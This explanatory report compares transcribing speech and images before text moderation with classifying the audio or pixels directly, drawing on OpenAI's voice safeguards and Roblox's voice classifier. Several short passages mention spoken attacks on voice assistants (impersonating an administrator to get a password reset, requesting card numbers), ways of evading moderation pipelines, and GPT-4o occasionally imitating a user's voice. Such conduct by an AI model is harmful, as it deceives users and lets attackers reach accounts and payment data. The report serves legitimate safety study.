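# Moderating speech and images: converting to text first versus classifying the signal directly

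## Two ways to check speech and images for harmful content

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a service's rules and deciding what to do about it. Large services use software to find much of this material. For written posts, they usually use a text classifier, a program trained on labelled examples that scores a passage for each kind of harm, such as threats or hate speech.

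Engineers can check speech and images for harmful content in two main ways. A cascade, which some engineers call transcribe-then-moderate, converts the recording or picture to text and runs a text classifier on the result. A native classifier classifies the sound or picture directly. A hybrid runs both and combines their outputs.

Two invented cases show how the parts fit together. In an online game, one player sends another the voice message "I know where you live", spoken slowly and quietly, with a car engine idling in the background. On a social network, a pupil posts a meme of a classmate's face pasted onto a wheelie bin, with the caption "Collection day is Thursday".

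### The voice message

A cascade starts with speech recognition, which automatically converts the audio into a transcript, usually with start and end times for each stretch of speech. The text classifier then scores the transcript. In this case it has only five words to go on, which are a familiar threat but also something a friend might say when offering a lift home.

The transcript contains only the words, and some of them may be wrong. Engineers measure these errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words that speech recognition wrongly inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the number actually spoken. If it turned "I know where you live" into "I know where you leave", the word error rate would be one in five, or 20%, and most of the threat would be lost.

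AssemblyAI's *Content Moderation*, the documentation of a commercial service, shows a working cascade. The customer uploads an audio file and receives transcript segments, each with timestamps, a category, a confidence score and a severity score. The sample is a news interview about wildfire smoke, and its first segment is labeled "disasters" with a confidence of 0.81 and a severity of 0.41. The same segment contains a transcription error, "Johns Hopkins University Varsity", in a professor's affiliation. The error does not harm the label here, but the text classifier has only the speech recognition output to work from.

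Native classifiers come in two main forms. The smaller form is an encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a neural network that turns a signal into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent its features. The head is a much smaller network that turns the embeddings into scores. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, built one on top of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to catch spoken attacks on voice assistants. It works as follows:

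1. The software pads or trims the clip to 30 seconds and measures its energy in 80 frequency bands, using overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds.
2. Whisper's encoder turns these measurements into a sequence of 1,500 embeddings.
3. The software averages the embeddings over time into a single vector, h = (1/T) Σ eₜ, where eₜ is the embedding at step t and T is the number of steps.
4. The head turns h into a probability that the clip is malicious.

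The team left Whisper's own parameters unchanged and trained only the head, which has about 130,000 parameters. Whisper can still produce a transcript, but the classification does not depend on it. The embeddings can carry pitch, pace and the sound of the engine as well as the words, so the head could in principle learn that this "I know where you live" is a threat. Whether it does depends on the training examples. Ranjan and colleagues see an advantage in the averaging step because it favours patterns that last through the whole clip over passing sounds, but this would be a drawback if the only harmful thing in a clip were one short scream.

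The larger form is an audio-language model, a large language model that accepts audio directly. The operator asks it for a verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025) writes the general scheme as f(x | G) = (y, c, e), where x is the input (text, image, video or audio) and G is a set of written policy guidelines. The output has a label y (safe or unsafe), the categories c that the input violates, and an explanation e in ordinary language. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained a model that generates its explanation, a chain of reasoning, before the verdict.

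### The meme

For images, the counterpart of speech recognition is optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts the text visible in an image. Here it outputs "Collection day is Thursday", which a text classifier would very probably pass because it could come from a council leaflet. To capture more of the picture, an engineer can add a captioning model, which returns a sentence describing the image, perhaps "a girl's face on a wheelie bin". The text classifier then receives both lines, but it can catch the insult only if the description includes the right details and the classifier has learned to interpret the two lines together.

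Plain OCR cascades are in commercial use. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes passing the extracted text to a moderation system that filters out profanity and hate speech. According to the post, some organisations do this before sending an image to a language model, which protects the model from malicious text and saves the cost of the call.

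A native image classifier takes the pixels as input. As with audio, it can be an encoder with a head that returns a score per category, or a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) that the operator asks for a verdict. The caption is part of the pixels, so either could learn to connect the face, the bin and the words. Other products, such as one Microsoft service, do not fit neatly under one design. The service takes a picture together with any text attached to it, runs OCR if the customer asks for it, and analyses everything at once. It returns a severity level for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It recognises at most 1,000 characters in an image and analyses only the first frame of an animated file.

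### From a score to a decision

When a system outputs a numeric score, the operator picks a threshold and flags every item that scores at or above it. AssemblyAI's default threshold is 50%, and customers can set it anywhere from 25% to 100%. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so no single setting is right for every service.

Engineers describe the result with three ratios. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Because recall and precision have different denominators, they can differ greatly when harmful items are rare.

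Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 voice clips, of which 1%, or 1,000, are harmful. At 60% recall, it catches 600 of the harmful clips and misses 400. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless clips. Of the 1,590 flagged clips, 600 are harmful, which is a precision of about 38%. Most of the flagged clips are therefore harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 1%.

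These numbers are realistic. *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), from the gaming company Roblox, gives 61% recall at a 1% false positive rate for the company's open-source native classifier.

If p is the share of items that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

Holding r at 60% and f at 1%, the base rate alone moves precision across almost its whole range:

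| Harmful clips among 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 60 | 999 | about 6% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 600 | 990 | about 38% |
| 31,700 (31.7%) | 19,020 | 683 | about 97% |

The last row uses the proportion of malicious clips in the test set of Ranjan and colleagues, 300 out of 947. Researchers often include many harmful items in test sets so that they have enough to measure recall, but a precision figure from such a set does not apply to a live service. Neither does the F1 score, which research papers often report, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the worked example with 1% harmful clips, the F1 score is about 0.46.

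### Platforms and AI assistants

Cascades and native classifiers are used on platforms, to check what users post or say to one another, and around AI assistants. For an assistant, the check is usually a guard model, a separate model that examines what goes into or comes out of the assistant. *ProGuard* (2025) defines the guard as a model that takes the user's query, the assistant's response if there is one yet, and a list of harm categories. It labels the query and the response "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a category if either is unsafe.

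When a platform misses a threatening voice message, the recipient suffers harm that the platform can't undo. But it can still act on the victim's report, and it can respond to a pattern of behaviour rather than rely on one clip. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes consequences that begin with warnings and become more drastic if the behaviour continues. With an assistant, the danger is what it does next. The spoken attacks that Ranjan and colleagues recorded include a caller posing as the system administrator to get a password reset, and a request for a customer's credit card number. An attacker may need to succeed only once, but a guard model that checks responses as well as queries has a second chance to stop the exchange.

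False alarms are also a problem for an assistant, because each one means refusing a customer's legitimate request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that its safeguard refused 0.05% of live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Its predecessor refused 0.38%, and the paper cites that rate, along with a 23% increase in computing, as a limit on the predecessor's practical use. The 1% false positive rate of the guard model in the worked example is well above both rates. A platform can tolerate a 1% rate more easily if a flag leads only to human review or a warning than if it leads straight to a ban.

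The time available for a check varies within each setting as well as between settings. A platform can hold an uploaded meme before showing it, or check it after publication. Recorded audio allows similar time. AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* documents a service for gaming and social platforms that only processes recordings in batches. Live voice chat allows much less time. A spoken conversation with an assistant allows about as little, because the user has to wait if the guard must clear each request before the assistant answers. Ranjan and colleagues list delay first among their complaints about cascades for this reason.

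The right of appeal differs most sharply, at least in the European Union. The Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a service that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user a specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision, the rule or law applied, and any use of automated means. Online platforms, other than small ones, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not settle them by automated means alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, though its decisions do not bind the platform.

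Users have used these rights to appeal 165 million decisions internally, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, and both figures cover every kind of content. Still, reversals on this scale mean that a platform needs some record of why it acted, and a score alone explains little about the reason.

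A person whose request to an assistant fails has fewer ways to appeal, and perhaps less need to, because rewording the request takes seconds. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and account restrictions among the enforcement actions that users can appeal, but does not list a single blocked reply. For users in the United Kingdom, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, which is reasonable for a suspended account but too slow to be much help during a conversation.

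The legal distinction between the two settings may still change. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated Roblox a very large online platform and ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the risks their services pose to minors. The complaint rules described above apply to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself extend them to blocked replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, and they say there is a case for including it in the risk assessment as a "related system".

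### Three positions

Supporters of converting to text first argue that most of the harm is in the words, so a service should reuse its existing text classifiers and written policies. OpenAI did this for spoken conversations with its GPT-4o model by running its existing moderation classifier on transcripts, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*.

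Supporters of direct classification argue that converting speech or images to text loses evidence and introduces errors, so the classifier should receive the original audio or image. Zhu and colleagues say that a transcript leaves out hostile tone, urgency and background sound.

Proponents of using both methods argue that some harms are in the words, some in the signal and some only in the combination, so a service needs a detector for each and a rule for combining the results. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of sexual content spoken in a child's voice.

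Everyone agrees that a transcript of the voice message leaves out the tone and the sound of the engine. The most basic disagreement is over how often such a loss changes the correct verdict, and the answer may differ between a gaming platform and a banking assistant. A related dispute is over errors, since a cascade passes speech recognition errors straight to its text classifier, and these may affect some speakers more than others. But a native classifier can also do worse on accents and languages that were scarce in its training data.

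The two camps disagree about speed and cost partly because they compare different systems. Ranjan and colleagues find that a cascade of two models run in sequence is slower than a small encoder and head. Kang and colleagues find that large audio-language models are slower and more expensive than their hybrid. Both findings can be right because "native classifier" covers systems of very different sizes.

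The two approaches also differ in how people can evade them. Someone trying to get past a cascade can attack the conversion step or the text classifier, while someone trying to get past a native classifier can only manipulate the signal. It is not obvious in advance which is easier. The remaining difference is how easily a moderator can explain a decision. With a cascade, the moderator can show the user the offending line of the transcript, which is hard to do with a score computed from sound. Zhu and colleagues respond that a native model can write out its reasons, but these are useful in an appeal only if they reflect what actually produced the verdict.

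## The case for converting to text first

A company that begins to moderate speech or images has usually moderated text for years. It already has working text classifiers, a large stock of human-labelled posts, and written rules that its moderators know. Supporters of converting to text first argue that the company should use all of these for speech and images, and that conversion is the simplest way to do so.

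The labelled posts are probably the hardest part of a text moderation system to replace. To train a classifier that detects threats directly from audio, a company needs recordings of threats and of harmless speech that resembles them, in every language it serves. Someone has to play each recording to label it, whereas a reader can judge most written posts at a glance. If the company converts speech to text first, it only needs to add a speech recognition model, which it can buy and which can be trained without examples specifically of harmful speech.

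A cascade also lets one policy cover every medium. Suppose a gaming company bans threats to publish a player's home address. The same text classifier can apply that rule to typed chat, voice messages and the words in a screenshot. When players invent a new slang term for the practice, the company updates one classifier. With a separate native classifier for each medium, it would have to retrain and retest each one, and until it finished, players could still use the term in voice messages after it was blocked in typed chat.

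The company can also replace each component separately, for example by adopting a better speech recognition model while keeping its text classifier. When the system makes a mistake, an engineer can compare the recording, the transcript and the verdict to find the component at fault. If the transcript of the invented voice message reads "I know where you leave", the error came from the speech recognition model.

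These savings are worth having only if most violations are in the words themselves. This is plausible for many kinds of harm. A racial slur, a request for bomb-making instructions or an attempt to get someone's card number is much the same whether typed or spoken.

### OpenAI's voice safeguards, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o processes text, audio and images in a single neural network, so it can answer speech with speech without a transcript. OpenAI still used transcripts to moderate it. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's prompts and the model's replies, and blocked the output for certain high-severity categories.

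OpenAI had some evidence that its safety work on text would carry over to speech. It took its existing text safety tests, had speech synthesis software read them aloud to GPT-4o, and ran a standard text classifier on transcripts of the spoken replies. The model avoided unsafe output on 95% of the tests in text and 93% in audio. When requests were harmless, it avoided refusing them 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio.

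The method let OpenAI reuse its datasets and tools, and such reuse is also the argument for the cascade. But every test began as written text, so the harm was already in the words. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real conversations. The result is good evidence that safeguards for text still work when someone reads the text aloud, but it doesn't measure what share of violations in real speech lies in the words.

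During testing, GPT-4o on rare occasions began to imitate the user's voice, which a transcript cannot show. OpenAI therefore built a separate audio classifier that ran while the model was speaking and stopped the output if the voice did not match the approved preset. The classifier checked only the voice, not what the model said. In OpenAI's internal tests, its recall was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Its precision was 0.96 in English, where about one alarm in 25 was false, and 0.95 in other languages, where about one in 20 was false.

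Those tests deliberately included wrong voices, such as human samples and other preset voices. The fault was rare in practice, so precision could be much lower in live use, as in the earlier example about base rates. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards could disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary. It built separate filters for music output, which a transcript also captures poorly.

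OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought such material might be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. Although this concern was partly about sound, the safeguard again relied on text. The moderation model checked a transcript of the user's request and blocked the reply if the request was for erotic or violent content. An assistant mostly speaks in response to requests, so its operator can prevent some harmful speech by blocking requests for it. A gaming platform can't do this with a threatening voice message, which has already been spoken when the platform receives it.

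OpenAI offered a similar method to outside developers. At a conference workshop, *Building voice agents with OpenAI*, Kundel (2025) demonstrated "transcript-based output guardrails", which are checks that a developer adds around a model and runs on the transcript of its reply. By default, these checks run after every 100 characters of the reply and again when the text is complete, according to *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of OpenAI's guide to building voice agents. A hundred characters take roughly seven seconds to speak, and the model generates the text faster than that, so the check can usually catch a violation before the user hears it.

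Checking the user's speech is harder. The English edition, OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, warns that the transcript of the latest utterance can arrive after the model has begun generating its reply. A developer who wants to check the request first has to delay the model's reply.

OpenAI's later statements about its own checks are less specific. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes "active classifiers" that can halt conversations in the Realtime API, which developers use to build live voice products. Neither document explains whether the speech classifiers process the audio itself or a transcript.

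In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a generation of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. When the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI designed these safeguards to be on par with those for its text models and added some specifically for voice. It uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement infrastructure for both.

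The card does not state whether the live checks run on audio, text or both. The responses it lists, such as the spoken message, would work with any of these.

In one of the card's evaluations, OpenAI transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, generated the model's response to each transcript and evaluated that response for safety. It chose difficult cases, in which its earlier voice models had not responded ideally, so the scores do not reflect ordinary use. In another evaluation, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech, much as it had done for GPT-4o.

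The new models matched or beat their predecessors throughout the synthetic evaluation. They mostly did so in the evaluation based on real recordings too, but GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content, against 0.97. Neither drop was statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations often have longer histories, more ambiguous context, and can have subtler failures. Prompts written from a policy are likely to be clearer violations than much of the content a live check has to classify.

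OpenAI also had internal and external testers try childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio, none of which a plain transcript would reliably reveal. But they tested the models with the system-level safeguards switched off, so their findings don't show how the live checks handle such cases. OpenAI's public record is firm evidence that a leading developer relied on transcripts in 2024, but it supports neither side for 2026.

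### Services that check transcripts

Companies that do not want to build a cascade can buy one, such as the AssemblyAI service from the previous section. Its timestamps show reviewers where each flagged passage is, so someone reviewing a two-hour podcast could go straight to it. In the sample news interview, the first flagged passage runs from 0.25 to 28.84 seconds. The service also gives a summary for the whole file, so a customer can sort recordings before anyone listens to them.

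AssemblyAI's labels cover subjects including hate speech, drugs, company financials and manga. Many of them identify a topic rather than an offence. The weapons label, for example, applies to text that discusses any type of weapon, so it could apply to a museum tour. There is no label for threats or harassment, so "I know where you live" might pass through even with a perfect transcript. This is a limit of AssemblyAI's categories, and a different text classifier could fix it. The design itself is also limited, because it needs speech to transcribe. When harmful content goes undetected, the company advises customers to check first that the file contains speech and not just background noise or music.

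For live conversations, LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents a cascade that sits between a developer's application and OpenAI's voice model. It works as follows:

1. When a session opens, LiteLLM turns off the model's automatic replies.
2. After each turn by the user, it waits for the transcript and runs the developer's guardrail on it.
3. If the guardrail blocks the turn, the user hears a spoken warning.
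4. If the turn is clean, LiteLLM tells the model to respond.

Making every reply wait for a transcript solves the problem of transcripts arriving late. The voice model still receives the user's tone because it takes in the original audio, although the safety check uses only the transcript.

### Giving a text model the whole picture

OCR alone is enough for a screenshot of a chat, where nearly everything that matters is text. For a meme like the one of the classmate on the wheelie bin, the engineer can add a captioning model, as in the previous section, and combine its description with the OCR output in one passage. The engineer then gives a language model the passage and the platform's written rule against bullying, and the model returns a verdict.

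The engineer can add more lines to the description. An object detector could list the objects in the picture, or the captioning model could answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the image shows a real person and whether someone has edited it. These questions steer the description towards details that matter for the rules, but they require extra computation and help only with insults the engineer has anticipated.

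Supporters like this design because a text model may know far more about slang, history and the platform's rules than a small image classifier. If an image combines a bin, a face and the words "collection day", the text model can connect them, provided all three reach it in words. An engineer can also read the intermediate text to see where an error arose. If the caption is only "a green bin on a pavement", the text model didn't receive the details it needed, and the captioning model needs improving.

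But a caption is a weaker substitute for a picture than a transcript is for speech. Word error rate measures how far a transcript departs from the words the person spoke, but a picture has no single correct description to compare a caption with. "A wheelie bin with a photo on it" contains no error, yet it leaves out the detail that makes the meme cruel. The captioning model has to select details before the text model checks which rule might apply. The later section on images covers how often this leads to wrong decisions on real memes.

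For some images, it makes no sense to start with a text description. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI uses tools such as the Safer classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a model card for the company's own image classifier for this material. The same rule can cover both text and images of this kind, but applying it to an image requires examining the image itself.

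### Text itself, or a head start?

Some of these advantages exist because text moderation is older, and they should shrink as tools for audio and images improve. Labelled data is the clearest example. The speech synthesis that OpenAI used to turn written tests into spoken ones could also turn labelled posts into training recordings for a native classifier. A company that has run a cascade for a year also has a year of recordings with verdicts attached, which it could train on. Either method would teach the native classifier mainly about words, and the second would pass on the cascade's mistakes. But for violations that lie in the words, the lack of labelled audio is temporary.

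Classifiers that work directly on speech or images can also use written policies. OmniGuard, described in the previous section, takes written guidelines and the content in its original form, so a company can keep one policy document without converting every recording to text.

A cascade gives the same words the same verdict whether someone types or says them, provided the transcript is correct and the classifier receives nothing else. A native model may not, even under the same policy. The cascade's consistency suits a ban on selling drugs, but it works less well for a sentence that is friendly in one tone and menacing in another. OpenAI treated speech differently from text when it restricted erotic and violent speech on the grounds that sound could make it worse.

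Converting to text makes it possible to replace one component and keep the other, because almost any text classifier can take the output of almost any speech recognition model. AssemblyAI offers its moderation with two of its speech recognition models. OpenAI sells live transcription as a separate model at $0.017 a minute, and also shows developers how to get a transcript from the voice model itself by sending it a second request with instructions to transcribe.

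Replacing one component still changes what the next one receives, so a company that swaps one part needs to retest the whole pipeline. AssemblyAI's documentation contains two sets of results for what appears to be the same wildfire interview. One transcript has a passage that begins "So what is it about the conditions", and the other leaves out the "So". The confidence that the recording contains high-severity health issues is 46% in one set and 32% in the other. AssemblyAI does not explain the difference, and it may have changed the text classifier as well as the transcription. Either way, a customer who relied on that figure could reach a different decision about the same interview.

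OpenAI now criticizes chained systems, at least for conversation. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that every handoff between models adds delay and can lose timing and context. One customer quoted there removed 23,000 lines of code by dropping its cascade. This is a product announcement, and a moderation cascade has fewer handoffs because it does not have to generate speech, but the complaint still applies to its first step, converting sound to text. GPT-Live-1 also supplies transcripts and the text of its replies, so a developer can stop using a cascade for the conversation and still check the text for safety.

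A text classifier never receives the speaker's voice, so it cannot treat an accent or a deep pitch as evidence of a violation, although accents can still affect its decision through transcription errors. Better audio models will not remove this advantage. OpenAI considered the related risk of judging people by their voices serious enough to train GPT-4o to refuse requests to guess a speaker's intelligence, race or criminal history from a recording.

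The claim that most violations lie in the words is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what people say and not the tools for checking it. Let w be the share of violations that someone could recognise from the words alone, and c the share of those that the cascade catches, after any transcription errors. If it catches none of the others, its overall recall is w × c. At the same false positive rate, it beats a native classifier with overall recall n when

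w × c > n.

Suppose that w is 90% and c is 80%. The cascade then catches 72% of all violations, which is more than a native classifier that catches 65% but less than one that catches 75%. The cascade's present head start comes from the gap between c and n. Better speech recognition and text classifiers can raise c, but under these assumptions they can't raise overall recall above w, which is 90% here.

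OpenAI's published tests do not provide an estimate of w, because they either start from written text or select difficult cases. Its value probably varies widely between services. It should be high for a banking assistant, whose users have to put their requests into words. It may be much lower in voice chat between video game players, who can frighten or humiliate one another through tone, and lower still for memes, which often depend on the contrast between an innocent caption and a picture.

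## The case for classifying audio and images directly

Supporters of classifying the signal directly start by arguing that some harm isn't in the words. According to Roblox, classifying voice chat depends on volume and tone as well as words.

Some harmful audio contains no words. A player can blast a siren into the microphone or moan at a stranger, and speech recognition will return an empty transcript or a few invented words. A detector for this kind of harm has to analyse the sound itself. It may also need to be specialised for non-speech sounds. Kang and colleagues report 82% accuracy on these sounds for the waveform classifier in their hybrid system, against 57% for Gemini 3, a general model that also accepts audio.

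The last argument for direct classification is that it takes less computing. Speech recognition builds a transcript piece by piece, while a moderation system needs only a handful of scores. Most conversation on a large platform is harmless, so a cascade there uses most of its computing to produce transcripts that nobody will need.

With pictures, a native classifier has the further advantage that it doesn't depend on a captioning model's choice of details.

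### Roblox's voice classifier

Roblox carries millions of minutes of voice chat a day. When it began to automate moderation of this chat, it had almost no labelled recordings. It estimated that it would need thousands of hours of labelled audio in each language, and that gathering them would take years. But it had long experience of moderating typed chat, and a text filter trained on messages that people had labelled. It therefore built a cascade to label recordings automatically:

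1. Software splits the audio into chunks wherever it detects silence between sentences.
2. An open-source speech recognition model transcribes each chunk.
3. The text filter, which combines a small language model with pattern-matching rules, marks the chunk with any violations it finds in the transcript.

This pipeline could have moderated live chat by itself, but Roblox decided against that because transcribing everything would be "prohibitively slow and resource intensive". Transcribing a sample was feasible because the company had to do it only once. Even the 250,000 hours (15 million minutes) of machine-labelled audio used to train its latest classifier are probably about a week of traffic or less.

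Roblox used the labelled chunks to train a native classifier. It first fine-tuned WavLM, an openly available speech encoder, on 2,300 hours of labelled chat. The results were good, but the model was too slow. A smaller version, trained from scratch on about 7,000 hours, was faster. The final candidate used distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a "teacher". Roblox used Whisper's encoder as the teacher and the compact WavLM design as the student. After training on 4,000 hours of audio, the student was about as accurate as the first model, with half the parameters and roughly half the processing time.

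The classifier takes up to 15 seconds of audio at a time, because three quarters of utterances in the chat were shorter than that. It gives a separate score for each category of violation, since one clip can break several rules. The first categories were profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating, and "other", which combined rare violations such as references to drugs or self-harm.

Roblox has released three versions of the classifier for anyone to use. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* describes the second.

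| Version | Languages | Machine-labelled training audio | Human-labelled training audio | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | 1 | 2,400 hours | None reported | 30.9% (English) |
| 2 (2025) | 8 | More than 100,000 hours | Some, amount unpublished | 59.1% (English) |
| 3 (2026) | 30 | 250,000 hours | 29,000 hours | 61% (30 languages, weighted by use) |

The last two recall figures are almost the same, but they cover different languages. Roblox reports that, on the eight languages both versions support, recall rose by 14% in relative terms and precision by 5%.

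Roblox also reported an area under the precision-recall curve of more than 0.95 for its 2024 classifier. This measure summarises precision across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing scores roughly the share of clips that are harmful, so the measure depends heavily on that share. Roblox tested the classifier on English clips with many violations, like those in abuse reports. In an English test set that its researchers described the same year, about 72% of the audio contained a violation, so random guessing would have scored about 0.72. Version 1's recall of 30.9% makes the technology of the time look weaker, although Roblox was already testing an improved model internally.

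Roblox says the compact classifier and the labelling pipeline are "equally accurate". It has not published a test of both on the same human-labelled clips, though it had everything it needed to run one. Without that test, it is unclear whether the classifier lost some accuracy by copying the pipeline or gained some from having access to the sound. The company also says its system is more accurate than human moderators. Human moderators supplied the labels for its tests, so supporting this claim requires a better reference, such as the agreed verdict of several people. Roblox has not described how it made the comparison.

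Roblox used the classifier mainly to warn people who broke the rules. After the first rollout, it said that reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4%. It later said that users in the United States were filing more than 50% fewer abuse reports per hour of speech.

These large effects are the best evidence that automatic moderation of voice chat does some good, but they are weaker evidence for the native design. Roblox has published no comparison group and made more than 40 safety changes in 2024, so the classifier may not have caused the whole effect. A cascade could also have triggered the same warnings. But if Roblox is right about the cost of transcription, it could not have run a cascade on every conversation, and the native classifier made the warnings possible.

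### What a classifier learns from transcript labels

Roblox's classifier receives sound, but most of its training labels come from text. Let x be a recording, T(x) its transcript and g the text filter. The pipeline gives the recording the label g(T(x)), and training adjusts the native classifier f so that

f(x) ≈ g(T(x)).

Suppose one player says "I know where you live" as a threat and another says it as a friendly offer. If the transcripts match, the pipeline gives both clips the same label. Training then penalises f for scoring the clips differently, even though a moderator would want it to. More data of the same kind won't help, because it brings f closer to the pipeline's judgement, not a listener's. A native classifier trained this way therefore has much the same ceiling as a cascade, which the previous section called w, the share of violations that someone could recognise from the words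 alone.

The imitation is not exact, and the classifier can sometimes do better than its labels. If speech recognition transcribes "live" as "leave" in one noisy clip out of ten, the classifier can learn what the threat sounds like from the other nine and may catch the tenth as well. This works only when the errors are roughly random. If speech recognition regularly gets a slur wrong in a particular accent, the classifier will learn to allow that slur in that accent.

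Tone can also affect the classifier's decisions indirectly. If people who use slurs tend to shout, the classifier may learn to treat shouting as a sign of a violation, especially when the words are hard to make out. That could help it catch some aggression that the transcript misses, but could also lead it to flag players who are shouting because they have just won.

To teach the classifier about tone reliably, Roblox needs labels from people who have listened to the recordings. When it released version 2, it acknowledged that labels from transcripts "can't fully capture the nuances" of voice chat. It first trained that version on machine-labelled speech, then fine-tuned it on human-labelled clips to adjust the boundary between violations and harmless talk and make the model more responsive to expressions specific to voice chat.

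English recall nearly doubled between versions 1 and 2. The human labels probably contributed, but Roblox also changed the architecture and used more than 40 times as much machine-labelled audio. It has not published results that separate the effects of these changes. In version 3, human-labelled audio makes up about a tenth of the total, though its influence could be larger than its share if Roblox again trained on it last.

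Which clips people label also matters. If Roblox picks those that the text filter found suspicious, its labellers will rarely hear a menacing clip with innocent words. Abuse reports are a better source of such clips because they come from people who heard what happened. Roblox used moderators' decisions on abuse reports to evaluate its first classifier, but it has not said where the 29,000 hours came from.

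A native classifier's training labels also go out of date when the rules change. In version 2, Roblox added a second classification head for data labelled under the old policy. Both heads share an encoder, so the model can still learn how people speak from the old recordings, while the main head learns only the current rules.

Harmful sounds without words are the least tested part of the system. In 2024, Roblox put a speech detector in front of the classifier to discard background noise. This made the system more reliable for people with noisy microphones, but sounds without speech might now never reach the classifier. Version 3 has a category for disruptive audio, but Roblox left it out of its published evaluation, so there are no public results for the violations where a classifier that works directly on audio should have its clearest advantage.

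### Adding text during training

Roblox's researchers have also tried making a native classifier more like a text model. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, gave their classifier transcripts during training but only audio when it was in use. A text encoder turned each transcript into an embedding y, and the speech encoder turned the audio into an embedding x. The training objective combined two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

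L = α · L_classifier + (1 − α) · L_text.

The first loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the version that worked best, the second was, for clip i,

L_text = −log [ exp(sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, τ is a scaling constant, and j runs over all the transcripts in the same training batch. This loss is small when the embedding of a clip is closer to its own transcript than to the transcripts of other clips. It pushes the speech encoder to represent what people said.

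All the training labels came from the automatic pipeline, while people labelled the test clips. The researchers measured average precision, which is similar to the area under the precision-recall curve and also tends to be higher for common categories. For English, with α at 0.1, the results were:

| Category | Share of test audio | Without text in training | With text in training |
|---|---|---|---|
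| Profanity | 64% | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4 | 37.9 |

Liu and colleagues found gains in most categories across five languages, and the mean rose from 58.2 to 62.8. An α of 0.1, which gives 90% of the weight to matching the transcript, worked better than 0.5 or 0.9. The native classifier improved as its internal representation of a clip became more like a representation of the words.

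This appears to weaken the case that tone is the main advantage of audio, and Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that detecting toxic speech depends heavily on its meaning. But their experiment could show little benefit from tone, because they trained the model to reproduce labels based on transcripts. Even if the encoder had captured a sneer perfectly, using it would have barely helped the model match those labels.

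The differences between categories are harder to interpret. Racism was about as common in the test audio as dating and sexting, yet the classifier was far better at detecting racism. Liu and colleagues point out that profanity and racism often come down to particular words, whereas bullying depends more on meaning. A text filter with pattern-matching rules can label slurs reliably but will miss a lot of bullying, so the classifier may have had poor examples of bullying to learn from. Bullying may also be harder to recognise in a short clip, even with good labels. Training the same model on human labels could distinguish between these explanations.

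### Guard models for images

Most of the recent classifiers that work on images directly are guard models, which are multimodal language models trained to return a safety verdict. Guard models differ in what they classify, and a model designed for one job can fail badly at another.

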